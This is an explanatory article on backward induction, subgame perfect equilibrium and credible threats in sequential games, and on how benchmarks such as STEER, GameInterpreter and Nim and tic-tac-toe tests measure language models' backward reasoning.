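# How language models reason backward through sequential games and judge whether threats are credible

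## Game trees, backward induction and credible threats

In a sequential game, players move one after another, and each can see what the others have already done. Examples include chess, a wage negotiation, and a dispute in which a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens across the road. The best move now depends on what the other side will do later, so a player should reason backward, from the last decision to the first. Threats are easy to make, but carrying one out often hurts the threatener as well as the victim. Reasoning backward helps a player work out which threats the other side would want to carry out when the time came, and therefore which ones to take seriously.

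Researchers have tested large language models on sequential games to find out whether the models reason backward or only produce moves that look sensible. This matters in practice because a model that bargains on someone's behalf will sooner or later receive a threat. The tests use a small body of game theory, most of it developed by 1975, and one small example illustrates nearly all of it.

### The entry game

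A game tree is a diagram of a sequential game, with a node for each decision, a branch for each action and payoffs at the ends. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) define such a game by a set of players, a tree with a single starting node (the root), a rule that assigns a player to each decision node, and a numerical payoff for each player at every end of the tree. "Perfect information" means that whoever moves knows all the earlier moves.

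In the entry game, one firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either accommodates it, which means sharing the market, or fights a price war. The entrant's payoff comes first in each pair:

```
Entrant
 ├── stay out ─────────────────────────► (0, 2)
 └── enter ──► Incumbent
                ├── accommodate ───────► (2, 1)
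                └── fight ─────────────► (−1, −1)
```

Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, gives the same example with payoffs in dollars. If the potential entrant stays out, the monopolist earns $5 million and the entrant can make $1 million elsewhere. Each firm makes $2 million if they share the market and nothing if they fight. The figures differ from those above, but each player ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

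A strategy is a complete plan, with one choice for each node at which the player might have to move. A player with three decision nodes that offer three, two and four actions has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 strategies. The plan covers even nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. One of Bonanno's justifications for this is particularly relevant to threats, namely that a strategy can represent what the *other* player believes this player would do. In the entry game, the incumbent's strategy must include a reply to entry even if nobody ever enters, because the entrant has to consider that reply when deciding whether to enter.

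### Two equilibria and an empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Here *s* is the full set of strategies, *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s strategy and *s*₋ᵢ is everyone else's. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ′, player *i*'s payoff *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) is at least *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ). Each firm in the entry game has two strategies, so there are four combinations to check.

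| | Incumbent: accommodate if entered | Incumbent: fight if entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: enter** | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| **Entrant: stay out** | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

"Enter, accommodate" is an equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 2 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. "Enter, fight" is not an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by changing its plan. "Stay out, accommodate" is not one either, since the entrant could get 2 by entering.

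That leaves "stay out, fight if entered". If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned, so it can't gain by changing its plan. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but a strange one, because planning to fight is harmless to the incumbent only as long as the entrant stays out. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it would accommodate.

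A threat is credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out should the occasion arise, and empty (or non-credible) if its maker would prefer not to. The incumbent's threat is empty, yet it sustains the equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains, this problem arises because Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what would happen at nodes that play does not reach, even though those nodes are often the reason play takes the course it does.

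Reinhard Selten fixed this problem in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a given decision node, treated as a game in itself. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins at the incumbent's node. Only the incumbent moves in the smaller one, so equilibrium there requires it to accommodate for a payoff of 1 rather than fight for −1. This rules out "stay out, fight if entered". "Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium in both subgames and is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

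### Backward induction

Checking every subgame by hand soon becomes tedious. Backward induction does the same job by solving the tree from the last decisions to the first and replacing each node by the outcome its player would choose. It needs a value function *V*, which gives each node a list of payoffs, one per player. At the ends of the tree, *V* is simply the payoffs printed there. The algorithm then runs as follows:

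1. Pick a decision node whose branches all lead to nodes that already have values. At the start, these are the nodes with nothing but ends after them.
2. Let *i* be the player who moves there. Find the branch with the highest value for *i* and record it as *i*'s choice.
3. Give the node the whole list of payoffs found at the end of that branch, including the other players' payoffs.
4. Repeat until the root has a value.

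The value of node *h* is *V*(*h*) = *V*(*h′*), where *h′* is the immediate successor of *h* that maximises *V*ᵢ. In the entry game, the incumbent compares 1 with −1 and accommodates, so its node takes the value (2, 1). The entrant then compares 0 for staying out with 2 for entering, and enters, so the root also takes the value (2, 1). The solution consists of the recorded choices, "enter" and "accommodate".

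Apt and Simon prove that the possible runs of this algorithm produce all the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game and nothing else. There can be several runs because, when two branches are equally good for the player who moves, the algorithm may take either, and the choice can change what earlier players should do. The solution is unique if no player is indifferent between two end points reachable from one of that player's own nodes. Anyone who marks a model's answers needs to check this condition first, since a game with ties may have several correct solutions.

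Lookahead depth is the number of successive decisions a player must work through to find the right move. For the entrant it is two, the incumbent's reply and then its own choice, but it can be much larger. In one of Bonanno's examples, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings the total to 100 or more wins. The first four moves alone need 10,000 nodes, so drawing the tree is impractical. But a player who has to move at 89 cannot reach 100 or stop the opponent from reaching it on the next turn. It follows that a player who has to move at 78, 67, and so on down to 1 can also be forced to lose. The first player therefore opens with 1 and afterwards answers every *n* with 11 − *n*. Someone who has memorised that rule can play perfectly without looking ahead, so a language model's win in a well-known game may not show that it reasoned backward.

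The algorithm in this strict form requires perfect information. Catonini and Penta (2026), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, point out that people also apply its logic to games where players cannot see each other's moves or do not know each other's payoffs, and that its meaning there is unclear. They propose a replacement that does not assume equilibrium. Many real threats lack perfect information because the victim does not know how much the threatener would mind a fight.

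### The same threat made credible

Suppose the incumbent has a warehouse of old stock that it wants to clear anyway, so a price war gives it 1.5 instead of −1, while all other payoffs stay the same. After entry, the incumbent fights, because 1.5 is more than the 1 it would get by accommodating. Its node takes the value (−1, 1.5), so the entrant would get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, and it stays out. "Stay out, fight if entered", which subgame perfection ruled out earlier, is now the only subgame perfect equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium. In general, the threat is credible when the incumbent's payoff from fighting is above 1 and empty when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the incumbent is indifferent, and both solutions are subgame perfect.

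None of the entrant's own payoffs changed, so an entrant that considers only those payoffs will make the same move in both versions of the game. If it hopes for the best, it enters both times and is right only when the threat is empty, and if it fears the worst, it stays out both times and is right only when the threat is credible. Either way, it gets one version right without judging the threat. A correct answer to one version is therefore weak evidence that a player has judged the threat, and correct answers to both are much better evidence.

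### Commitment

An incumbent can make an empty threat credible through commitment, a step taken in advance that removes or penalises the option of backing down. Suppose that, before the entrant decides, the incumbent signs a contract to pay a third party 3 if it ever accommodates. Accommodating, which was worth 1 in the original game, is now worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the −1 from fighting. The entrant can see that the incumbent would now fight, so it stays out. The incumbent ends up with 2 instead of 1 and never pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, and the incumbent should be willing to pay up to 1 for the contract itself.

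The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic in the 1950s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), on that year's economics prize, credits his analysis with inspiring Selten's. Schelling's central observation was that a player can gain by worsening its own options. For example, a general may burn the bridges behind the army so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat, or a firm may send a negotiator who has no authority to concede. In the 1970s Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit applied the idea to markets. A firm may build an expensive plant with low running costs because the plant commits it to high output and makes its competitors less aggressive.

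A commitment has to be hard to undo, and the other side has to learn of it in time. A contract does not deter an entrant if the incumbent can quietly cancel it, or if the entrant hears about it only after entering the market. Commitment is also dangerous when two parties bind themselves to incompatible demands, because neither can then back down.

An incumbent can deter entry without committing to fight every time. If the entrant expects a fight with probability *p*, its expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 2/3. An incumbent that can bind itself to fight with probability 0.7, for example, will therefore keep the entrant out. Schelling wrote about threats that leave something to chance, and thought them easier to believe because they expose the threatener to a smaller expected loss.

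Simply announcing "if you enter, I will fight" removes no option and imposes no penalty. In the standard analysis, the announcement does not change the payoffs, so the solution stays the same.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) argue in *Credible Threats* that anger can lead people to carry out threats even when doing so loses them money. In one version of their game, the first player can share, which gives them $7 and the second player $13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept, which gives the first player $17 and the second $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If the second player cares only about money, the threat to punish is empty, because accepting leaves them $3 better off. But suppose their utility is their own money minus θ × frustration × the first player's money, where θ measures how prone they are to anger and frustration is the gap between what they expected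 and the best they can still get. If they expected $13, their frustration after a grab is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth 0, so they punish if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If they expected the grab, they feel no frustration and accept the $3.

On this theory, a threat can become credible because both sides believe it. That belief raises the threatener's expectations, and so makes them angrier if the other player grabs. In their laboratory experiment, Dufwenberg and colleagues found that threats shifted beliefs, increased costly punishment and deterred grabbing. A threat's credibility therefore depends on everything the threatener cares about, which may include more than the money shown in the game tree.

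### Four reasons to depart from the solution

A language model may be able to reason strategically even if it doesn't make the move that backward induction selects. There are at least four possible explanations for its choice, and two of them involve no mistake in reasoning.

The model may miscalculate by misreading the tree, comparing the wrong player's payoffs at a node, or copying a value up the tree incorrectly. This was a serious problem for earlier models. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which models such as GPT-4 could not consistently pick the best option even in simultaneous-move games with two players and two actions each. Some researchers improved play by adding separate modules to do the calculation.

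A model may also fail to look far enough ahead. An entrant that notices the −1 at the end of one branch, and stops without asking whether the incumbent would choose that branch, has looked one decision ahead when it needed to look two ahead. Sun and colleagues report that models of that period often lost track of earlier information in games that required several levels of reasoning, and that having a model predict later moves made it better at anticipating opponents. A player with little time may have good reason to stop early, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing rationality with computing power, but the resulting move is still wrong for the tree.

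The model may instead give weight to something besides its own payoff. In an example from Bonanno, Amy and Beth are dissolving a partnership worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or 70–30 in her own favour, and if Beth refuses they go to court, which leaves Beth with $20,000 after fees. If Beth cares only about money, she accepts $30,000, so backward induction leads Amy to offer 70–30. But if Beth resents the uneven split enough to give up $10,000 to refuse it, the same method leads Amy to offer the even split. Bonanno writes that assuming without evidence that players are "selfish and greedy" is a common mistake, which game theorists themselves sometimes make.

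The same thing can happen in the entry game. An incumbent that wants to finish as far ahead of its rival as possible will fight, because accommodating puts it 1 behind and fighting leaves the two level. Its threat to fight is therefore credible. It is hard to know what a language model "wants" from payoffs in a prompt, since it cannot spend them, and the wording of the instructions may determine whether it tries to maximize its own points, beat its rival or reach a fair result.

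Finally, the model may expect its opponent not to maximise payoffs perfectly. The calculation from the discussion of commitment applies here too, so an entrant that puts the chance of a fight above 2/3, for whatever reason, is right to stay out. Backward induction relies on a strong assumption about what the players know of each other. Apt and Simon present Robert Aumann's theorem that, in games with no relevant ties, play reaches the backward-induction outcome if the players' rationality is common knowledge. This means that all of them are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Without that assumption, the textbook move may no longer be the best one.

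Doubts of this sort are reasonable when the opponent is human. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a range of games once each. In every game, people played much as the theory predicts under one set of payoffs but departed from it sharply when the payoffs changed. Level-*k* reasoning, a model of limited reasoning, is one way to describe such opponents. A level-*k* player best responds to a level *k*−1 player, starting from a naive level 0. A language model trained on human writing might well predict that its opponent will play as people do, though its move alone would not show this.

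Only miscalculation and short lookahead are failures of reasoning, and the move alone does not distinguish them from the other causes. The experimenter can test whether the model can solve the last step by asking what the incumbent would do after entry, before asking for the entrant's choice. Telling the model that its opponent is a program that maximises its own payoff removes most doubt about the opponent. Telling the model to maximise its own payoff similarly reduces uncertainty about the model's aims. Without these steps, an experiment can show that a model departed from the solution, but usually not why.

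### Reasoning-trained models

The age of the model matters too. Earlier language models typically began their answer at once, or after a few lines of working if the user asked for them. A reasoning-trained model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the simplest form of that training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever tendencies produced the correct attempts. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes these models as generating and comparing several outcomes before they settle on an answer. They were new at the start of 2025. Developers have since started training all major general-purpose models this way, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than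 our annual report can track*.

Backward induction suits such a model well. Each step is simple, but the solver has to keep the value of every node it has finished, and a written chain of reasoning can record those values. This training should therefore reduce miscalculation and extend lookahead, and results from before 2025 are a poor guide to current models' abilities in either area. It is less likely to change a model's objective or its assumptions about its opponent. If a recent model departs from the solution on a tree as small as the entry game, its objective and assumptions are probably the first things to check.

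## Textbook questions about game trees, and trees handed to a solver

The simplest way to test whether a model can reason backward is to describe a whole game and ask for the solution. The question states the payoffs, there is no live opponent, and the examiner has an answer key. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind. It divides economic rationality into 64 "elements", narrow skills ranging from arithmetic to auction design, and provides multiple-choice questions for 49 of them.

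Backward induction and subgame perfect equilibrium are separate elements, although the two skills are equivalent in finite games with perfect information, by Apt and Simon's theorem. If a model does much better on one element than the other, the wording of the questions is a likely reason.

### How STEER writes and marks its questions

For each element, the researchers wrote templates, each with a model example and instructions on what makes a good question. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote variations on the templates. The templates differ in subject (finance or medicine, for example) and in difficulty, up to "grade 13". Backward induction has separate tests for two-round and three-round games. The process produced 24,500 questions. The researchers checked 2,450 by hand and judged 98.5% of those valid.

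Raman and colleagues report two kinds of score. Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Normalized accuracy adjusts for the number of answer options, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

Their example of a backward-induction question describes the following game in words, with Alice's payoff first:

```
Round 1: Alice
 ├── A ──► Round 2A: Bob
 │          ├── C ──────────────► (4, 3)
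 │          └── D ──► Round 3A: Alice
 │                     ├── G ───► (6, 2)
 │                     └── H ───► (3, 6)
 └── B ──► Round 2B: Bob
            ├── E ──► Round 3B: Alice
            │          ├── I ───► (5, 4)
            │          └── J ───► (1, 7)
            └── F ──────────────► (2, 5)
```

In this question, play has reached Round 3A and Alice must choose the strategy that maximizes her own payoff. The answer is G, which gives her 6 instead of 3. The tree has three rounds, but the question takes only one comparison to answer, so the lookahead depth is one.

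Solving the whole tree takes more work. Alice would choose G in Round 3A, so Bob compares 3 from C with 2 from D and chooses C. She would choose I in Round 3B, so Bob compares 4 from E with 5 from F and chooses F. Alice therefore opens with A, which gets her 4, rather than B, which gets her 2. But even asking for the opening move would be a poor test, because a model that only looked for Alice's largest payoff, the 6 under A, would also choose A. Bob's choice in Round 2A is a much better test. His largest payoff there, the 6 at H, tempts him towards D, so he has to notice that Alice would never choose H.

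The example for subgame perfect equilibrium has the same weakness. Player A offers player B $30 out of $100, and both get nothing if B refuses. The intended answer is that B should accept, which again takes one comparison. This answer assumes that B cares only about money. Raman and colleagues state that they adopt this convention and that it is not right for every circumstance. The harder templates may well need more lookahead than these two examples, but a high score on either element does not by itself show that a model can look several moves ahead.

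### Scores from 2024 and 2025

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, nearly all from 2023. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 63.6% of answers correct and a normalized accuracy of 0.33. Llama-2 7b did worst, with 9.1% and −0.43. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model probably often failed to give any of the listed options.

GPT-4 Turbo's normalized accuracy was about 0.75 on the easiest questions and about 0.5 in grades 3 and 4, and from grade 9 upwards it did roughly as well as guessing. The most relevant element here is Best Response, which states the opponent's action and asks for the reply with the highest payoff, the step that backward induction repeats at every node. GPT-4 Turbo scored −0.12 on it, slightly worse than guessing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.21. The format may have been the cause, since many questions at that level present payoffs in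 a table and the researchers note that models can struggle with tables. All these scores are for models working without help. Asking a model to explain its reasoning or showing it up to three worked examples raised its overall performance.

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on STEER questions. One was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It answered 86% of the questions on subgame perfect equilibrium correctly, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 20% for Gemma-2-9b. The printed scores are consistent with about 50 questions per element, so each could be off by several points, but the 27-point gap over GPT-4o is too large to attribute to chance. Across all the multi-agent elements, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 63%, while Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct, a model of the same size and family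 without that training, averaged 51%. This fits the expectation that long written reasoning helps with game trees.

Zhou and colleagues describe STEER's game questions as "noisier" than another set of games they used, and one of STEER's own examples supports this. The example, from a related element about incomplete information, is an entry game in which a firm chooses between staying out, entering aggressively and entering passively. It gives payoffs only for staying out, so the question can't be answered.

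*STEER-ME* (2025), the successor to STEER, does not update the game-tree scores because it covers non-strategic microeconomics, in which people and firms respond to market prices and do not have to predict one another's moves. The older scores are now outdated. A current reasoning-trained model should have little trouble with a three-round tree with printed payoffs, though this is an inference from the 2025 results, not a measurement.

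Anyone who runs these questions on newer models also has to check the marking. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark against the raw responses. The original marking program had recorded its own default values as the models' choices, and the answer key had a wrong equilibrium. The first error is especially likely with reasoning-trained models, because they can use up their output limit on hidden reasoning and never give an answer, which a careless marking program then records as a move.

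### Having the model write the tree for a solver

A computer program can carry out backward induction on a small tree without error, so there is little need for a language model to do the arithmetic. The model can translate a verbal description into a game tree and leave the solving to ordinary software. (The alternative, prompting the model to perform the induction itself, belongs with the entry games.)

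*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) presents GameInterpreter, a system in which a language model writes a short Python program that builds the game tree in Gambit, an established software package for analysing games. Gambit can then compute the equilibria.

Imperfect information was the main difficulty. When a player cannot tell which of several nodes they have reached, the tree must group those nodes into an "information set", and the player must make the same choice at all of them. If two firms set prices at the same time, for example, the tree shows one firm moving before the other, and an information set shows that the second firm has not seen the first one's price. Models that wrote the whole tree in a single step usually got these groups wrong.

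GameInterpreter therefore works in two stages. In the first, the model sees three worked examples and writes only the lines of code that define the information sets, with its reasoning in comments. If each player can see all earlier moves, the model writes that none are needed. In the second, the model receives this output along with the game description and writes the full program. If the program crashes, the system returns the error message with advice on common bugs, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix the program.

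Deng and colleagues tried this on 18 games with three models released before 2025, generating five trees per game. They checked by hand whether each tree matched its description, including the order of moves, the information sets and the payoffs. With the full system, the models got this many games right:

| Model | Perfect information, at least one tree of five right | Perfect information, all five right | Imperfect information, at least one tree of five right | Imperfect information, all five right |
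|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

The "at least one" columns make the system look better than it is, because a user who does not already know the correct tree cannot tell which of the five to keep. The share of individual trees that are correct better reflects what such a user would get. GPT-4o got all 35 of its perfect-information trees right and 40 of its 55 imperfect-information trees, or 73%. GPT-4 got 30 of 35 and 27 of 55.

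In games with imperfect information, most of the improvement came from the first stage. With the error messages but without that stage, GPT-4o solved only 2 of those 11 games even once. The number of nodes mattered less than whether information was perfect. GPT-4o was right in all five attempts at a perfect-information game with 17 decision nodes, but in only two of five at Nuclear Crisis, an imperfect-information game with five decision nodes.

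Writing code also helped with very simple games. One of the 18 is a market entry game with two decision nodes and three end points, the same shape as the entry game above. GPT-4o got this tree right in two of five attempts when it had to write Gambit's file format directly, but every time when it wrote Python code instead.

Deng and colleagues also ran the system on 112 game descriptions that other researchers had written. Nearly all described simultaneous games with two players and two actions each, and many presented the same game through different everyday stories. The system translated 102 correctly on the first attempt and the other 10 on the second, so the choice of story made little difference, at least for games that small.

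### Having the model supply the payoffs as well

GameInterpreter starts from a description that already specifies the game, but real disputes rarely come with a list of moves, let alone payoffs. The system in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) starts from an ordinary account of a situation and uses language models (GPT-5 by default) to supply the moves and payoffs.

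One module identifies the two players, what is at stake, and the unit and range of the payoffs. Another writes a short role for each player, and a separate model plays each role. The two models take turns building the tree. On its turn, a model proposes one to three actions or ends the path, and the user sets the maximum depth. Another model, meant to be neutral, reads each complete path and gives each player a payoff, with a brief reason. A conventional program then finds the subgame perfect equilibrium by backward induction. A final model explains the result and recommends a decision.

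A user can inspect every branch and payoff, which is an advantage over a bare recommendation. But Pehlke and Jansen tested only the part of their system that maps how factors in a logistics problem influence one another. They do not report how often the game trees or payoffs are sensible.

### Errors that a solver cannot catch

Handing the game tree to a solver removes calculation errors, and greater depth is a problem only when the tree becomes too large to solve. However, the solver cannot check whether the tree represents the game correctly.

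Suppose a model translates the entry game and writes each pair of payoffs in the wrong order. Staying out becomes (2, 0), accommodation becomes (1, 2), and a fight still gives (−1, −1). The code runs without an error, so nothing prompts the model to check its translation. Since the incumbent would accommodate, the solver compares 1 from entering with 2 from staying out and returns staying out as the entrant's best move. In the real game, the entrant should enter. The same can happen if the model leaves out a branch, reverses the order of moves or gives a player information they would not have.

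Deng and colleagues caught such mistakes by reading the trees. They propose automatic checks, such as comparing the number of players and outcomes with the description, but counting would not catch the swapped payoffs.

When a language model invents the payoffs, there may be no description to check them against. In the entry game, the incumbent's threat to fight is credible if fighting is worth more than 1 to it. Two models that estimate this value at 0.9 and 1.1 nearly agree about the incumbent, but the solver gives them opposite advice. The hard part of judging a real threat is estimating how much the other side would mind carrying it out, and in this kind of pipeline a language model still makes that estimate. The user can at least rerun the solver with slightly different payoffs, which takes almost no computation, and distrust any recommendation that changes.

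### Answering a question and playing a game

A model that answers textbook questions correctly may still play differently, because the questions supply things that the model has to work out for itself in play. STEER's question about Alice includes instructions to maximize her payoff and to assume that Bob will choose optimally. It also identifies the situation as a game, lists the moves and offers a few answers to choose from, whereas a model negotiating by email gets none of this help.

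*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in repeated simultaneous-move games where they had to work out what type of opponent they faced. The models' beliefs about the opponent became less accurate as the task required more steps of inference, and in the hardest setting they were sometimes close to chance. The quality of the models' moves did not follow the same pattern. Although these games were not sequential, the result is a reason not to infer a model's move from its answer to a question about the opponent.

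Zhou and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B further on economics problems, with no practice in playing against anyone, and report that it then behaved more rationally in games. Textbook skill therefore seems to carry over to some extent. One of their measures was how often the model reached a Nash equilibrium when it played against itself, which is a loose standard for sequential games. "Stay out, fight if entered" is a Nash equilibrium of the entry game, so an entrant that gives in to an empty threat could count as a success.

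## Nim and the 11–20 game: does the model work through the steps?

A model may depart from a game's solution because it favors fair outcomes or does not expect its opponent to follow the solution, and its moves alone rarely reveal the cause. The cause is much clearer in games that one player wins and the other loses. The players have nothing to share, so generosity and trust play no part. A winning strategy also works against any opponent, so the player does not have to guess how the other side thinks. If a model is playing to win and gives up a winning position, it has either miscalculated or not looked far enough ahead.

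An experiment with chess players shows how much the choice of game matters when testing backward reasoning. In *Checkmate* (2011), Levitt, List and Sadoff had strong players try the centipede game, in which two people take turns either to claim most of a growing pot or to pass. The backward-induction move is to claim it at once, but the chess players almost never did. Many of the same players solved "race to 100", the running-total game described earlier. Players' choices in the centipede game were not systematically related to their success in race to 100. Someone who saw only the centipede results might have concluded that chess experts can't reason backward.

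### Solving Nim backward, and solving it by rule

In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one or more piles. Consider a version with a single pile, where each move removes one, two or three stones and whoever takes the last stone loses. Backward induction starts from the smallest pile:

| Stones left | Options | Player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must take it | loses |
| 2, 3 or 4 | can leave 1 | wins |
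| 5 | must leave 2, 3 or 4 | loses |
| 6, 7 or 8 | can leave 5 | wins |
| 9 | must leave 6, 7 or 8 | loses |

A player facing 7 stones therefore takes 2, leaving 5. If the opponent then takes *k*, the player takes 4 − *k*, which leaves the opponent with the last stone.

There is also a shortcut, because the losing piles are the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (1, 5, 9, 13 and so on). Someone who knows this can take 3 stones from a pile of 100, leaving 97, without considering any later moves.

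With several piles, a player may take any number of stones from one pile, and the shortcut is less obvious. Write the pile sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. A common starting position has piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

```
1    0 0 1
3    0 1 1
5    1 0 1
7    1 1 1
```

The columns contain two, two and four 1s, all even numbers, so the second player can force a win. If the first player removes the whole pile of 7, for example, the second player makes the counts even again by cutting the pile of 5 down to 2. Checking whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s is known as calculating the Nim-sum. When taking the last stone loses, the rule changes near the end, and a player whose move will leave only piles of one stone should leave an odd number of them.

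A game from this position can last 16 moves, so the rule replaces a lot of lookahead with a short calculation. The rule is more than a century old and almost certainly appears in every large model's training data. As with race to 100, a model could therefore play perfectly without looking ahead.

### Nim and tic-tac-toe in 2026

GTBench (2024), a benchmark in which language models play competitive games, reported that they fell far short of optimal play in Nim, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. That result is now out of date for Nim. Rada and Lisý extended GTBench in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* and published results for nine newer models in August 2026. Each model played 100 games of Nim against a program that never makes a mistake, and the model moved first in half of them. The games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and the player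 who took the last stone lost. The models also played tic-tac-toe under the same conditions.

Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have made it, and left out positions where every legal move was equally good. In Nim, this rule leaves only the 50 games in which the model moved second, because the first player starts in a losing position. The table also includes one disguised version of each game.

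| Model | Nim | Nim, disguised | Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 95.5% | 97.9% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.0% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 96.1% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100% | 99.4% | 94.9% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99.2% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
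| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 nano chose correctly 95.5% of the time at Nim but still lost 6 of the 50 games it could have won. Each game had two or three moves that mattered, and one mistake was enough to lose against a perfect opponent.

Every model did at least as well at Nim as at tic-tac-toe, which most people would find easier. Rada and Lisý attribute this to Nim being playable with a formula, whereas tic-tac-toe requires a player to spot threats and blocks on a board. They also note that Gemini 3.1 Pro played Nim perfectly with only about 700 tokens (word fragments) per move, about a third as many as GPT-5.4, which suggests that it calculated the Nim-sum directly. If so, the Nim scores are mainly evidence that the models can do arithmetic.

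The disguises were meant to reduce the role of memory. In the disguised Nim above, players add stones until the piles reach fixed targets, and whoever completes the last pile loses. In the disguised tic-tac-toe, players crossing a river 15 units wide take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to exactly 15 wins. The numbers 1 to 9 fit in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15, so claiming three winning lengths is the same as completing a line in tic-tac-toe.

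The models usually recognized Nim despite the disguise. Summaries of their reasoning named it in at least 71% of cases for every model, and a model can use the rule without naming the game. The tic-tac-toe results are more informative. In a disguised version where players claim numbers from 6 to 14 and need three that add up to 30, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries but played 99.1% of its moves correctly. Rada and Lisý conclude that the remaining mistakes come more from reasoning at the moment of decision than from faulty memory. This seems right for tic-tac-toe, but their Nim results can't settle the question.

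Connect Four has a much larger tree and no comparably short rule. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a search program that judges positions by simulating 5,000 random continuations. They lost all 30 games, making about ten moves per game on average, whereas a perfect defence lasts at least twenty. They beat a random player every time, so they understood the rules. The experiment is small and the opponent strong, but it indicates that these models did not look far ahead in a game they could not play by formula.

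How long a model reasons also affects how well it plays. GPT-5 nano played 73%, 84% and 88% of its tic-tac-toe moves correctly at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and wrote about seven times as much at high effort as at low. GPT-5 mini rose from 76% to 92%. A reasoning-trained model's score is therefore hard to interpret without its effort setting.

### Fixed habits in Nim's less famous relatives

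Games that are just as solvable as Nim but less well known can also help separate lookahead from recall. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 1.5 models and the small Qwen3-4B on single positions with one correct move. These models are old, but the comparison between games is still useful.

On average, the models found the correct move in 89% of Nim positions. They found it in 37% of positions in Fibonacci Nim, where a player may take up to twice as many stones as the opponent just took. The figure was 27% for Kayles, where players knock down pins and can split a row into two separate games, and 18% for Chomp, where players eat blocks from a grid. Backward induction solves all four games. The gap is about what one would expect if the models knew the rule for winning at Nim but could not work out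 the other games from scratch, though the positions may also have differed in difficulty.

Oh and colleagues also had the models restate the problem and write down a general strategy before choosing. Average accuracy rose to 98% at Nim, 47% at Fibonacci Nim and 40% at Kayles, but only to 24% at Chomp. Nobody knows a simple rule for winning Chomp on every size of board, so the models had less to retrieve.

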